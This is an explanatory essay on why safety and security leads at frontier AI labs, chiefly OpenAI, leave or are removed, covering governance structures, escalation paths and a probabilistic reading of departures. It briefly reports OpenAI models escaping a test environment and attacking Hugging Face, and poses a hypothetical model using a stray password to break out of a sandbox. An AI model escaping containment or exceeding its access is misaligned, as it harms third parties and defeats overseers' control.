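# When AI safety and security leads are replaced after raising concerns, and what it says about how the labs are governed

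## What safety and security leads do, and how they come to be replaced

According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI removed Aleksander Madry as head of preparedness in July 2024 and gave him a job focused on AI reasoning. He had run the team that looked for catastrophic risks in the company's models. OpenAI said he would still do core safety work. Less than a week after the reassignment, a group of Democratic senators wrote to the company to ask how it was meeting its public commitments on safety.

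Those facts are consistent with both an ordinary transfer and the sidelining of a manager whose job was to find problems. People have argued over later cases in much the same way. Most of the cases arise at frontier labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

A control function is a part of a company whose job is to check the parts that build and sell. In a bank, the control functions are risk, compliance and audit; in a frontier lab, they also include safety and security. A safety lead is a manager responsible for finding and reducing the harm a lab's models could do. A security lead is a manager responsible for containing models under test and protecting the company's systems, data and model weights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.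 The most senior security lead is often called the chief information security officer, or CISO.

### What each role covers

AI labs usually divide safety work among several leads. In May 2024, OpenAI listed separate heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science (the study of how to make models do what their developers intend) and security.

OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025. The salary was $555,000 plus equity, and chief executive Sam Altman warned applicants that it would be "a stressful job" (Rogelberg, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, 2025). According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the listing placed the post in the company's Safety Systems organisation. The holder would develop threat models, run capability evaluations and set risk thresholds.

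A threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about, and a capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help bring it about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for severe risks, meaning those that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the first idea to release, and OpenAI's evaluations test whether a model gives useful help across them. A model that could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat is rated High and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat is rated Critical and needs adequate safeguards while it is still in development.

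A security lead keeps intruders out of the lab's systems and, increasingly, keeps models from getting out. The same rulebook treats insiders as a threat along with hackers. For High models, it requires that employees get access only to what they need for their work, that more than one person approve changes to critical infrastructure, that on-call staff watch the logs around the clock, and that outside auditors check the controls.

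Containment has become a larger part of the job since July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In August, while OpenAI was still testing a later model, Astra, it used measures such as isolating test environments, restricting network and tool access, and strengthening encryption of the weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused Astra work that didn't meet these requirements. By November, OpenAI had cut whole training clusters off from the internet and was testing the barriers by having its strongest models try to break out, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

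The two roles overlap more than their titles suggest. OpenAI's rulebook covers the possibility that a model with strong hacking skills that can act alone for long periods could get past sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring, and undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. A security lead who doubts the test environment therefore also casts doubt on the safety lead's results.

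### What they decide, and whom they answer to

Leads decide a lot about evidence but much less about launches. Under the 2025 rulebook, evaluation results go to a Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The group approves threat models, decides whether the rules cover a given model, and judges whether that model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are enough.

The group only recommends whether to launch. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. That person can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The company's board can reverse the decision.

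OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In its November account, the company says it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, but it says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

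Safety staff can still hold up a great deal of work when the company backs them. In August 2026, Amelia (Mia) Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that however long it took to fix training runs that did not yet meet new requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). But Glaese has authority over research as well as safety, and a lead with authority over safety alone would probably have needed someone else to give the order.

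Glaese's role dates from a July 2026 reorganisation that put the safety teams under an executive who also oversees research, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which drew on Wired's reporting. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said safety would get "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, ranks below Glaese. The leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement report to Jain, according to a spokesperson's statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

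There are good reasons to build safety work into the research and product teams. People may file warnings with a central risk team that nobody acts on, and its members may work too far from the engineers to know the models well. But The Next Web pointed out that a central team gives regulators, reporters and employees a named group responsible for safety decisions, and that once the work is split, no single team can see all the risks.

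OpenAI's board is even further removed. Its safety committee has had an independent chair since September 2024, but company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, according to OpenAI's announcement that month. The committee can demand its own reports, but otherwise it learns about risks largely from the managers it oversees. Anthropic involves its board more directly in special cases. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, must both approve if the company goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

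### How a warning travels, and where it can stop

Escalation means taking a concern to a higher level inside the company, up to the board. Suppose a researcher at a lab with OpenAI's 2025 rules is testing an unreleased model on hacking tasks three weeks before its launch. In one run out of two hundred, the model finds a stray password and uses it to reach a computer outside the sandbox.

She tells the lead for cybersecurity risk, who may take the run for a fault in the test set-up and not pass the warning on. The warning can also be lost when the results are written up. The automated evaluations have preset scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, and one odd run in two hundred may not change the model's score. The report to the advisory group is supposed to include any noteworthy observation that affects how to read the results, so somebody has to decide that this run is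 noteworthy.

Suppose the lead does think so, and reports it to the head of safety and then to the executive over research and safety. That executive has a launch date to consider and may reasonably ask for another fifty runs first. If the report reaches the advisory group in time, the group can endorse the safeguards, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. Under the rules, it must keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The chief executive may then agree that the risk is real, judge it small, and launch. The board could overrule the chief executive, but only if it learns of the password in time.

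Stopping a report at one of these points would usually be right, because tests constantly turn up oddities and a company that sent each one to its directors would get little done. But it is hard to tell afterwards whether someone stopped a report on sound judgement or for convenience, because the record looks much the same either way.

The formal route for safety recommendations has changed. In December 2023 Madry told Bloomberg, in a story reprinted by The Edge Singapore, that his team would send a monthly report to the advisory group, whose recommendations would then go to both Altman and the board. In the 2025 version, the recommendations go to company leadership, and the board gets "visibility into processes" and the right to ask for more. On paper, at least, this gives more discretion to the executives between the advisory group and the board.

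The researcher can also bypass her managers. Under OpenAI's rules, any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework through a separate internal channel, or ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. Using that channel or going to a regulator may count as whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company.

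### Who controls the lead's job

The executive who receives the warning often wants the launch, and often also controls the lead's post, budget and reporting line. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release a model and how much money and staff the safeguards get. The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Altman himself advertised the preparedness post and announced who had got it (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). For some months in 2024, he also sat on the board committee that oversaw safety, and Fortune (2024) expected his membership to draw scrutiny. The company reconstituted the committee without him that September.

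Security leads face a similar problem, because extra controls slow down research. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that staff took security concerns to OpenAI's top leaders and its board, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security and responds decisively to the risks it finds. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive over product development, has since taken charge of securing internal systems. He still has products to ship, but he has the standing to get the security work done, and in August 2026 he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure.

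This conflict of interest means that the executive best placed to remove a lead for good reasons also has a motive to do so for bad ones. It can exist without anyone acting in bad faith. The executive may honestly think a warning is overblown, and may be right, since leads misjudge risks too, and some leads are poor managers. Executives do have reason to listen, because a disaster would badly hurt the company. In 2026, OpenAI did pause training and hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

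### The ways a lead leaves

A departure is a removal if the company decides on it, whether by dismissing the employee, reassigning them or abolishing the post, and a resignation if the employee decides to leave.

When a lab dismisses someone, the two sides often disagree about why. OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers in 2026 for mishandling sensitive information and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out", but the three dispute this account in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Reassignment draws less attention, and the lead stays on the payroll, perhaps with interesting work, as Madry did, but loses the post from which they could object.

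A reorganisation can abolish a lead's post. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team but does not dispute that its areas of work now have separate leads. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led preparedness since February, now works on the implications of self-improving AI. That is a narrower brief, so the change might also count as a reassignment.

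Some leads resign in protest and say so. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, left in May 2024 after what he described as a long disagreement with its leadership, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Others leave for reasons unrelated to safety, such as illness, exhaustion or a better offer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) covered the safety departures at OpenAI alongside a wider turnover of executives before the company's planned stock-market listing. Twelve executives had left by mid-August, according to a Business Insider count cited by The Next Web. One of them, Brad Lightcap, who had been finance chief and operating chief, left to start something new.

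Many departures fall between these kinds. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving, just as the company merged safety with research under a new vice president (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). He formally resigned, but only he could say whether he would have stayed under the old structure.

Critics who think a removal was improper usually suspect retaliation, which means punishing an employee for raising a concern. The punishment can be a dismissal, a smaller budget or a lesser job. Companies that retaliate seldom admit it, so the dispute tends to be about whether the stated reason for a dismissal is a pretext, meaning it isn't the real reason. A pretext can be true, as when an employee did break a rule, but one the company ignores when other people break it.

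The chilling effect is the harm done when other employees keep quiet because of what happened to someone who spoke up. It depends on what they believe happened, which may be wrong. The researcher with the stray password will consider what she thinks happened to the last person who reported something similar. If the company had good grounds for dismissing that person but kept them confidential, she may still stay silent.

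## How much a departure can tell an outsider

Outsiders know even less than the researcher's colleagues do. They usually learn that a safety lead has gone, that the lead had warned about something, and what the company said afterwards. This doesn't show that the warning led to the departure, because companies pay safety leads to give warnings. Madry's team at OpenAI, for example, planned to send a report every month. If it kept to that plan, he would have lost his post within about a month of a report whatever the date.

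If an engineer complains once in ten years and loses his job the following week, the timing is good evidence that the complaint led to the firing. The EEOC, the US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, notes in its guidance on retaliation that employees often establish this link by showing that the punishment came soon after the complaint. Safety leads give warnings as a routine part of their job, so timing is weak evidence in their case unless the warning stood out from the others.

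### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move someone's opinion. Here it is the probability of the departure if management suppresses warnings, divided by the probability if management doesn't. An outsider multiplies her initial odds that management suppresses warnings by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, her odds stay the same, because the departure was equally likely either way.

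The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that a lab's management suppresses warnings. She picks one of the lab's safety leads and watches for a year. A lead has a 40% chance of leaving within the year at labs that suppress warnings and a 20% chance at other labs, so a departure doubles the outsider's odds. If the lead leaves, those odds become 6 to 7, a probability of about 46%. She should still think it slightly more likely than not that management does not suppress warnings.

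Now suppose the company dismisses the lead soon after a documented warning and gives no written reason. Say this happens to 10% of leads a year at labs that suppress warnings and to 2% elsewhere, a ratio of 5. Multiplying the outsider's earlier odds of 3 to 7 by 5 gives 15 to 7, or about a 68% chance that the lab suppresses warnings. That justifies serious suspicion, but it leaves nearly one chance in three that the lab does not.

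The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Someone who began at 10% would reach only 36% after the same dismissal, and someone who began at 60% would reach 88%. This is probably why a lab's critics and defenders can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about what it means. Nobody has measured these ratios for AI labs, but the formula is still useful because anyone applying it has to ask how often a well-run lab would lose a lead in the same way.

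### How often leads leave anyway

Suppose a lab has five lead posts and each has a 20% chance of losing its holder in any year (again, invented figures). The chance that nobody leaves in two years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. So the chance of at least one departure is about 89%, and of two or more about 62%.

If suppressing warnings doubled the yearly turnover to 40%, the chance of at least one departure would rise to about 99%. The ratio of 99 to 89 is about 1.1, which would raise the outsider's estimate from 30% to 32%. A departure is weaker evidence here than in the earlier example, where she had chosen one lead in advance, because any of the five could have caught her attention and at least one was likely to leave under any management.

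The invented 20% is close to the little data available. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, put retention at 67% for OpenAI, 78% for Google DeepMind and 80% for Anthropic, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that the Anthropic figure is the share of employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. OpenAI's figure is equivalent to losing about 18% a year. Even at Anthropic's rate, a lab with five leads would have a 67% chance of losing at least one within two years.

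Those figures cover employees in general, and leads may have longer or shorter tenures. A larger dataset from Zeki Data doesn't help settle this, because it tracks 20,900 people in technical roles at ten companies but leaves out managers and executives (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

In the same article, five current and former DeepMind employees attributed departures to cash-heavy offers from rivals, stock in companies about to go public, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, and low morale. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have since left. DeepMind had also reassigned most of the original authors within a year, according to the Financial Times. So a lab can lose or move a large part of a team without any obvious quarrel over safety.

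### Several departures under one executive

Suppose three leads leave under the same executive. If each departure has a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying the ratios gives 8, and the outsider's estimate rises from 30% to 77%. But she can multiply them only if the departures are independent, meaning that under either kind of management, one lead's leaving would not make another's more likely.

Departures are rarely independent. If the executive merges three teams and all three leads leave because they dislike the new structure, one decision has caused all three departures. The combined ratio might then be little more than 2, which would put her estimate back near 46%. People also follow colleagues. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two fellow AlphaFold researchers soon joined him, as Nolan reports. Two months later Jeff Dean,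 Google's long-time chief scientist, and three other senior figures left to launch a start-up together.

The departures may all have happened because the executive ignores warnings. A cluster of departures makes a common cause more likely, but it doesn't identify the cause. It would be much better evidence if three leads each described a different warning, with a date, that the same executive had buried, because their accounts might not have matched.

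### Exit and voice

The likelihood ratio also depends on what leads do when management ignores them. In the standard account of this choice, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain in the hope of changing it (voice). Loyalty tends to keep them complaining for longer, but his account predicts that they will leave if complaining fails. A loyal safety lead would probably raise the same concern with management several times before resigning, so a resignation months after the first warning may still be a response to management ignoring it.

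When critics leave, the organisation also faces less pressure. Hirschman thought public school officials might welcome the quiet after the parents who complained had moved their children to private schools. Likewise, a lab that has lost its most persistent critics may receive fewer warnings, and an outsider could mistake that for an improvement.

Hirschman at first assumed that leaving (exit) generally takes no sacrifice unless loyalty is involved, while speaking up (voice) is a burden. He qualified this after the protests over the US invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings reminded him that people don't always find it a burden to speak up. Leaving can also mean giving up a lot of money. OpenAI has reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, along with $20 million or more in extra equity, to stop employees joining a start-up run by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever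 (Nolan 2025). A lead who gives up that much with no job lined up probably has a serious grievance, while one who moves to a rival for better pay may have only a minor one, or none.

Hirschman offered no formula for how the drawbacks of exit and voice determine what people do. His account suggests which conclusion the evidence supports, but not how strongly.

### Whether the lead was pushed

Reporters often try to find out whether a lead resigned freely or under pressure. Researchers have studied the same question for decades about the chief executives of listed companies, where they can use press releases and share prices as evidence. Their estimates of how many are forced out range from 3% to 40% (Tayan, 2017, *Retired or Fired*).

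Exechange, a research firm, scores each departure from 0 to 10 for how likely it is that the company forced the executive out. It gives one point for each of nine possible red flags, such as short notice, a vague reason or faint praise, and a 10 if the company openly says it fired the person. *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (Larcker, Tayan and Watts, 2022) applied the scores to 1,399 departures. Only the words "terminated", "removed" or "separated" clearly pointed to a forced exit. "Retired", "resigned" and "stepped down" appeared with a wide range of scores. Board Agenda's *Most CEO resignations may be terminations* (2022) reports that about 29% of the chief executives had probably been forced out, 23% had probably left freely, and the other 48% fell in between.

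*Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) avoids classifying departures as forced or voluntary. Instead, it estimates how often chief executives leave when their companies are doing very well, and attributes any departures above that rate to worse performance. By this measure, poor performance explained close to half of all departures, although earlier studies had classed only 20% as forced. It also explained 41% of the departures that a standard method had labelled voluntary.

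A researcher could in principle compare how often safety leads leave after a disputed warning with how often they leave at other times. But this would require many departures and a reliable record of warnings, and each lab has only a few such posts.

The reasons people give for leaving can be true and still leave a lot out. In the summer of 2026, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, the AI start-up she co-founded, saying that the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position. Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). The new job may have been the focused position she wanted, but an outsider would not have learned from her first statement where she was going.

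Outsiders can't tell whether a company suppresses warnings just from knowing whether it forced a lead out. Companies also force out bad managers, and a lead can resign voluntarily because nobody would listen to their warnings.

### What makes a case more or less telling

Some details should raise an outsider's suspicion:

- A dated warning that reached whoever decided on the removal. A manager who never heard of a warning can't have punished anyone for it, and EEOC says a retaliation claim fails unless the decision-maker, or someone who influenced the decision, knew of the complaint.
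- A short interval between an unusual warning and the removal. A long interval doesn't clear the company, because the opportunity to retaliate may take time to arise.
- A changed reason. The lead might hear about poor performance at the dismissal meeting, for instance, while reporters hear about a restructuring. Sometimes the company has an innocent explanation, such as something it discovered in the meantime.
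- A weaker successor post. If the next lead can no longer reach the chief executive or hold up a launch, management may have objected to the job itself. If it hires someone equally stubborn with the same powers, it more likely objected to the person.
- A later event that bears the warning out. This shows that the warning deserved attention, although it doesn't show why the lead left. A lead who warns about forty dangers will also be right about a few of them by luck.

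A successor's powers are a more useful clue than their background. Larcker, Tayan and Watts found that companies promoted an insider 89% of the time after a voluntary departure and 41% after a probable dismissal. But exechange counts the choice of successor when it scores a departure, so part of the difference comes from the scoring.

A departure is weaker evidence of poor governance if the lead had a better outside offer, because that offer might have drawn them away from a well-run lab too. The offer doesn't rule out a dispute, since people whose warnings aren't acted on are more likely to respond to recruiters. A departure is also weaker evidence if it was part of a company-wide reorganisation that treated comparable posts outside safety in much the same way.

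A proven breach of the rules can greatly weaken the case for retaliation, unless it is only a pretext. The EEOC gives the example of a saleswoman with an excellent record whose employer fires her for swapping a shift without 48 hours' notice, shortly after learning that she had given evidence for a colleague. She did break the rule, but staff commonly swapped shifts on the same day without trouble, so the dismissal could well be retaliation. In another example, managers see an office manager's online post asking for a discrimination lawyer, and the company later fires her for unauthorised overtime and breaches of its finance rules. Her claim fails even though the managers knew about the post, because the company had already disciplined her in writing and enforced the rules against other employees.

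### Which cases become public

Outsiders hear about a skewed sample of departures. Some people who leave have promised not to criticise the company, as OpenAI's former exit agreements required, and others settle a dispute on confidential terms. Those who do speak are likely to be angrier than the rest, or better able to bear the risk. Companies often decline to discuss individual employees, so the public may get a detailed account from the person who left and only a sentence from the company.

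A departing lead's silence is poor evidence that they left satisfied. James Mattis resigned as US defence secretary in late 2018 after deep disagreements with President Trump, but he refrained from criticising him publicly until June 2020, as Public Books' *Listen Closely* recounts.

Reporters also choose which departures to cover and how to describe them. Fee and colleagues (2015), in a passage quoted by exechange, argue that the press may be more likely to call a departure forced when the company is doing badly, even if the real reason is the same. Press coverage of AI labs probably follows a similar pattern. A lead who left OpenAI for a better job just after the Hugging Face attack would have attracted more suspicion than one who did so in a quiet month.

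Even the most suspicious-looking case can happen by chance if people watch enough leads. The invented 2% used earlier is the yearly chance that a lab which does not suppress warnings dismisses a given lead soon after a documented warning and gives no written reason. With three such labs and five leads at each, the chance of at least one such dismissal in two years is about 45%. Reporters would very likely cover it, but they would have no reason to write about the other leads, some of whom had given equally blunt warnings and kept their jobs. Studies in other industries have measured how often people who raise concerns suffer for it, but there is no such count for the labs.

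## Safety leads moved, dismissed or reorganised out at OpenAI

Between May 2024 and October 2026, eight people who led safety or policy work at OpenAI resigned, changed jobs or lost their posts. OpenAI seems to have made the decision in four of these cases. In two of those four, the person is known to have objected beforehand, one to a planned product and the other to the company's treatment of its critics.

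OpenAI began 2024 with three main safety teams. Superalignment studied how to control future AI systems smarter than people. Preparedness assessed catastrophic risks from the models the company was building, and Safety Systems worked on the safety of the models it released. By August 2026, each team had lost at least two leaders.

### Jan Leike and the Superalignment team

Leike ran the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. When the company announced the team in 2023, it pledged 20% of its computing power to the work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Both men announced in the same week of May 2024 that they were leaving. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we finally reached a ...", according to ABC News' *A former OpenAI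 leader says safety has 'taken a backseat'*. NBC Los Angeles reports that he said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, sometimes without enough computing power for its research.

Altman replied that Leike was right and that "we have a lot more to do". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved some of its members elsewhere. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over as head of alignment research. He left for Anthropic that August, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

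The public learned of Leike's long disagreement with OpenAI's leadership only when he left, so outsiders cannot tell when he raised his concerns or who heard them. His complaint about computing power is easier to check, because OpenAI had promised a specific share. According to Obsolete, Fortune reported that the team never received it. If so, OpenAI broke a public commitment on safety, whatever Leike's reasons for leaving.

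Sutskever's exit is harder to interpret. He said he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him. He was also one of four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. He later said he regretted his part, but the episode could explain his departure even if there was no dispute over safety.

Fortune (2024) reported that about 30 OpenAI employees had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the work people do, and that only about 16 of them remained by August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had already left, said that nobody had coordinated the exits and that people were "sort of individually giving up".

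Miles Brundage, who led a team studying how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI, resigned that October (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). According to Obsolete, he left partly because of limits on what he could publish, and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. OpenAI also disbanded his team.

Many of these people may have been reacting to the same change, OpenAI's turn towards products. If so, an outsider learns little more from the fourteenth exit than from the first few.

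### Two heads of preparedness

Madry's reassignment in July 2024 was a removal because OpenAI made the decision. CNBC did not name the executive responsible. OpenAI did not announce the move, which The Information first reported. There is no public record of Madry giving a specific warning beforehand, and his team's regular reports to management are private.

The senators sent their letter after Madry's reassignment, so it can't have been the cause unless OpenAI knew it was coming. A month earlier, current and former OpenAI employees had written in an open letter that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". That gives some idea of how tense the summer was, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI reassigned Madry.

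Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team, and Tejal Patwardhan ran it day to day. An anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that, at one point, Madry was the only person at OpenAI with both a safety job and real power. The employee may not have known how much influence everyone else had. But if the description was right, OpenAI lost a safety lead with real power by moving Madry, even if it had a good reason to move him.

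Madry's later decisions make retaliation a less likely explanation. He stayed at OpenAI for nearly two more years and left in May 2026, saying he wanted to work on how AI could transform the economy. In October he announced he was returning, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). He wrote that AI progress had entered a different regime and that safety now had to be a central priority.

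Jakub Pachocki, who had replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, said he had asked Madry to return and work with him on the pace of AI progress and what it should mean for OpenAI's strategy. La Nación's *“Prioridad central”: un exjefe de Seguridad de OpenAI vuelve a la compañía* (2026) quotes Altman as grateful that Madry had "accepted our request".

Executives seldom invite back someone they pushed out for being a nuisance, and the person seldom accepts. But either side could have changed its mind in two years. OpenAI also had a strong reason to want a well-known safety researcher that autumn, because it had just rated a model's hacking abilities Critical for the first time. As Pachocki describes it, Madry's new job is about strategy. It doesn't put him back in charge of testing models for catastrophic risks.

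Candela left the post even more quietly. In April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become "an intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare. He presented the move as his own choice, saying that he had gone into management in 2009, had felt increasingly cut off from hands-on work, and had not contributed any code for 11 years. OpenAI said that he had been closely involved in preparing the new version of its Preparedness Framework and was now working on things "he's really excited about". No warning or quarrel has become public.

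Obsolete reported Candela's move alongside complaints about OpenAI's testing. The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and the company had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI suggested that the claim about testing time was unfair and said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a report because it was not a frontier model. No public evidence connects these disputes to Candela's decision, though disputes like these could make a safety lead's job unpleasant.

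With the head of preparedness post vacant, OpenAI moved its governance work to the Safety Advisory Group and spread the rest across several teams. It then restored the post and appointed Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026. He had left the role by August, so none of its three holders lasted a year.

Short tenures can weaken oversight even without retaliation. A lead needs time to learn what the company has promised and to notice when it breaks a promise. A former employee told Obsolete that OpenAI kept safety procedures so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

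The same turnover affected the safety committee that OpenAI set up under its board in May 2024. The committee included Altman, other directors and five company managers. Eleven months later, only two of the five managers, the head of security and the chief scientist, still had the same or similar jobs.

### Ryan Beiermeister

Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president for product policy, the team that sets rules for how people may use the company's products. Her dismissal became public in February 2026. She had opposed a planned ChatGPT mode for adult conversations and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation, according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI dismissed her over an allegation about her conduct, which she denied, and said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

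Of the removals at OpenAI, Beiermeister's comes closest to what critics fear. She objected to a particular product, rather than giving the general cautions that a policy lead gives every week, and she lost her job soon afterwards. But if a fair investigation upheld the allegation against her, OpenAI would have had grounds to dismiss her whatever she thought of the product. If the investigation was unfair, or if other managers kept their jobs after similar findings, the allegation may have been a pretext.

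To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know whether the complaint came before or after her objections, who investigated it, and whether the investigators answered to anyone with a stake in the product. Companies have good reasons to keep this information private, including the complainant's privacy. So her warning and dismissal are public, but the evidence on whether one led to the other is not.

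### Joshua Achiam and the Mission Alignment team

OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team that month, after 16 months. The team's purpose was to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). OpenAI confirmed that it had reassigned the members, and it made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist".

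OpenAI removed Achiam in the sense that it abolished his role, although his new title sounds like a promotion and he may well have wanted it. Four months earlier, he had criticised the company on X for sending subpoenas to nonprofit groups that were critical of it. He wrote, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", that this did not "seem great", and he warned against OpenAI becoming "a frightening power". He was objecting to how OpenAI treated its critics, not to the safety of a model, and the timing alone doesn't show that he lost his team because of the criticism.

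In July 2026 Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, told colleagues that he was leaving after nearly nine years and did not point to any one reason, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises a Wired report. OpenAI did not name a replacement. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) gave 24 July as the last day of a senior safety and policy executive, apparently Achiam, and noted that several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic.

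Achiam was chief futurist for about five months. A critic could see his departure as a removal in two steps, in which OpenAI took away his team and he resigned once he had little left to do. Achiam may equally have tried a new role and decided that nine years was enough. For OpenAI's governance, the loss of the team in February matters more than the departure in July of one person with a broad brief.

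### Johannes Heidecke and the merger with research

Three days after Achiam told his colleagues he was leaving, Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that Heidecke was leaving too. Heidecke had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and had run Safety Systems since Lilian Weng left in 2024. His team's work included the evaluations of dangerous capabilities that the Preparedness Framework calls for.

His exit followed the merger of the safety and research teams under Mia Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the merger in a memo to staff. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, and by mid-August an OpenAI spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety".

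Jain reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint. The change may be smaller than it looks, because The Next Web counts it as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has put its safety organisation under a research lead. Heidecke may therefore also have reported to someone from research.

There is no public record of Heidecke raising a warning. Chen thanked him for his contributions, but another departure that summer suggests that such thanks reveal little about how someone came to leave. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in a blog post that Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, had led her organisation "through a formative period", Axios reports. According to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, Brockman had called Dresser in August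 to tell her that her time at the company was coming to an end. No similar call to Heidecke has been reported, though Chen's thanks can't rule one out.

Dresser's removal also suggests that OpenAI was not singling out its safety staff. One source told Axios that people saw the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. If that included Heidecke, OpenAI publicly gave closer integration as the reason while people close to the company privately gave another, and a second reason is one sign of a pretext. However, the source was anonymous and was talking about the executives as a group.

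Two other people with related jobs left that summer. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year. With Achiam and Heidecke, that makes four in about six weeks, though the reorganisation could explain several of these departures.

### The Preparedness team in August 2026

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree mainly about whether "disbanded" is the right word for the Preparedness team, whose work has gone to separate leads. The newspaper hasn't withdrawn its report. The Next Web, which repeated the story, added OpenAI's denial and admitted it should have asked the company for comment first.

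OpenAI had described much the same arrangement in April 2025, when it said several teams shared the preparedness work. It then went back to a single head, but returned to separate leads within six months of hiring one. This suggests OpenAI hasn't settled on how to organise the work. It also makes the latest change look less like a move against Scandinaro, who had given no public warning.

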